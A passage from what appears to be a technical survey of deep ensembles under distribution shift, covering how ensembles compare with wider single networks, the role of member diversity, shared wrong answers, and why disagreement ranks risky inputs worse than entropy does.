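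The line also predicts how the gain from combining models should change under shift. On the accuracy line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1, a member with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall to 84.8%, and an ensemble with 95% would fall to 87.9%. The member's error rises from 7% to 15.2% and the ensemble's from 5% to 12.1%, so the gain grows from 2 to 3.1 percentage points while the EIR falls from 29% to about 20%. Measured in points, an ensemble with no special robustness would therefore appear to gain more from combining on shifted data.

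Abe and colleagues also matched specific pairs, including the ensemble of four ResNet18 networks and the single network four times as wide mentioned earlier. The ensemble had an accuracy of 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, and the wide network had 94.28% and 86.26%. The two also remained largely similar image by image after the shift. Their per-image improvements in Brier score over one ResNet18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two equally accurate ensembles.

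The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width without checking that the wider network matched the ensemble, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a single network that did. Strong artificial corruption may also contribute to the difference. Abe and colleagues found that single networks can deviate from the line under such corruption, although ensembles and single networks still overlapped. Their result does not imply that every larger network can replace an ensemble. They concede that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network.

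### Whether diversity is the reason

An older explanation for why ensembles work well under shift is that their members differ more on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the ensemble suitably less confident there. Abe and colleagues tested this explanation using the split introduced earlier, which divides the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction into the variance between members and the members' average uncertainty.

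The variance was higher on shifted images, but each network's predictions on them were also less certain. When Abe and colleagues compared original and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same. The differences were mostly a few per cent or not statistically significant, with scattered exceptions under heavy corruption. Shift therefore adds images of the kind on which the members already differed, but hardly changes how much they differ on images with a given level of uncertainty.

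Some models behave differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian calculation, to a small artificial data set. The model's variance was much higher away from the training data, even at a fixed level of noise. They therefore warn against treating a deep ensemble's variance as a measure of what the networks have not learned.

Their diversity measures compare probabilities, not labels, so the result does not transfer directly to the pairwise disagreement rate. It still makes a similar result plausible, because networks that are each nearly undecided will often predict different labels.

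In some studies, more diverse ensembles still perform better. Mariet (2022), in *Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks*, found that several diversity measures correlated with lower ensemble loss, and that the correlation was weaker on shifted data. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues, who agree that diversity is why an ensemble beats its own members but deny that it gives the ensemble something a better single network would lack.

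The correlation can also change sign, as it did in the surveys of language models. On corrupted images, *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) reports that diversity in predictions correlated negatively with ensemble accuracy. Diversity in attributions (which parts of the image drove each prediction) correlated less negatively. Weak members may be the cause here too, since corruption produces many of them.

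Abe and colleagues studied only neural networks, and they expect many of their results to depend on the networks being large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Tree-like models may be different. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, analyse regression models that divide the input space into random cells and predict from the average label of the training points in a cell. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Training points can then be scarce where the test inputs fall, so a single random partition may have too few points in the relevant cell to give a stable average. Averaging several partitions draws on more points and removes scatter between members that the shift created. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that a large enough ensemble learns at the best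 possible rate under a class of severe shifts, and their bounds require more members as the shift gets worse.

### Counting shared wrong answers

The disagreement rate leaves out the errors that matter most in a vote, those on which the members agree. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measure these errors directly as "wrong agreement", the share of inputs on which two members give the same wrong label. They also measure "wrong disagreement", the share on which both are wrong but give different labels. The two shares add up to the double fault.

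In this study the shift is between the members' training sets, and the test images are ordinary. Hepburn and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained networks on them separately. One kind of ensemble combined two networks with the same initial weights, one trained on each half, with networks whose weights lay between theirs. All of these were in one basin, the region of low loss described earlier. The other kind combined networks with different initial weights.

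| | Wrong agreement | Wrong disagreement | Double fault | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, one basin | 19.7% | 4.5% | 24.2% | 71.2% |
| ResNet, different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 18.6% | 77.5% |
| VGG, one basin | 19.6% | 4.3% | 23.9% | 71.6% |
| VGG, different starts | 11.2% | 7.6% | 18.8% | 77.4% |
| Fully connected, one basin | 24.5% | 16.5% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| Fully connected, different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 39.1% | 52.1% |

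For the two convolutional architectures, members from one basin shared a wrong label nearly twice as often as members from different basins, and their vote was about six points less accurate. Fresh initial weights preserved the vote's accuracy better than different training images did. The gap was small for the fully connected networks, whose weights differed greatly even within a basin.

These figures don't isolate the effect of shared errors, because the in-between networks may also be weaker members. Hepburn and colleagues found that such networks can lose up to 15 points of accuracy even when the loss barely rises. They also averaged over only two ensembles with different starts. Still, the same counting would be useful on labeled shifted test data, since a rise in wrong agreement lowered the DER in the example at the start of this section.

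### Disagreement as a warning on single inputs

Disagreement can help a user decide which individual predictions to distrust, for instance to send them to a human reviewer, as well as predict the gain from voting and estimate average error. The obvious rule is to send the inputs on which the members disagree most.

The usual alternative to ranking inputs by disagreement is to rank them by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when the ensemble's average probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. Like the uncertainty measure in Abe and colleagues' test, this entropy is the sum of the members' average individual uncertainty and their disagreement. Disagreement here is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' probabilities lie from their average. Ranking by disagreement alone ignores the members' individual uncertainty.

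Consider three inputs, five members and two classes:

| Members' probabilities for class A | Average | Pairs with different labels | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 55%, 55%, 55%, 55% | 55% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 40%, 80%, 90%, 95%, 95% | 80% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 0% | 0 | 0.06 |

If the averages are calibrated, the ensemble's chance of being wrong is 45% on the first input, 20% on the second and 1% on the third. Entropy ranks them in that order. Disagreement, in either form, ranks the second input highest and gives the other two the same score, despite their very different chances of error. If the members are all wrong about the third input, neither entropy nor disagreement detects the error.

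Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, measured the harm in a simulation. Each member's raw score for a case consisted of the true signal, an error shared by all members and a private error. In 40% of cases, which represented shifted data, the private errors could be up to six times as large as usual. The ensemble averaged its members' probabilities, and reviewers could check the 10% of cases with the highest warning scores.

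In all 40 settings, with 3 to 50 members, disagreement caught fewer of the ensemble's errors than entropy did, by 13 to 65 percentage points. A score that combined confidence and scatter, using the simulation's true parameters, beat entropy by at most 3.7 points. Disagreement fell further behind entropy as members were added. Where the private errors in shifted cases were six times the usual size, the gap grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty.

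Averaging explains this. The members' private errors make them disagree but largely cancel in the average, while the error they share remains and causes no disagreement. For ensembles that average raw scores, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at a given average score, knowing whether a case is shifted can change its chance of being wrong by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of members. If the private errors are three times as large in shifted cases, their formula limits the change to about 22 percentage points with three members and 1.3 with fifty. Adding members therefore makes shifted cases easier to recognise, but knowing that a case is shifted becomes less useful for predicting error.

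The evidence comes entirely from simulated two-class data, and the simulation leaves out some of the ways real ensemble members can be badly calibrated. If all the members were overconfident on shifted data, the uncertainty in their individual predictions would be less informative, and entropy would lose some of its advantage.

Shared confident errors remain a problem for both scores, and a robotics experiment provides an extreme case. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. These networks output numbers, so disagreement is the spread of their predictions. When the simulated floor became slippery, prediction error rose by a factor of 2.79, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its former level. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting,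 which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak found that the failure occurs because the networks make little use of how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is the only evidence that the floor is slippery. All three networks therefore make the same wrong prediction, and Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble of the same design would too.
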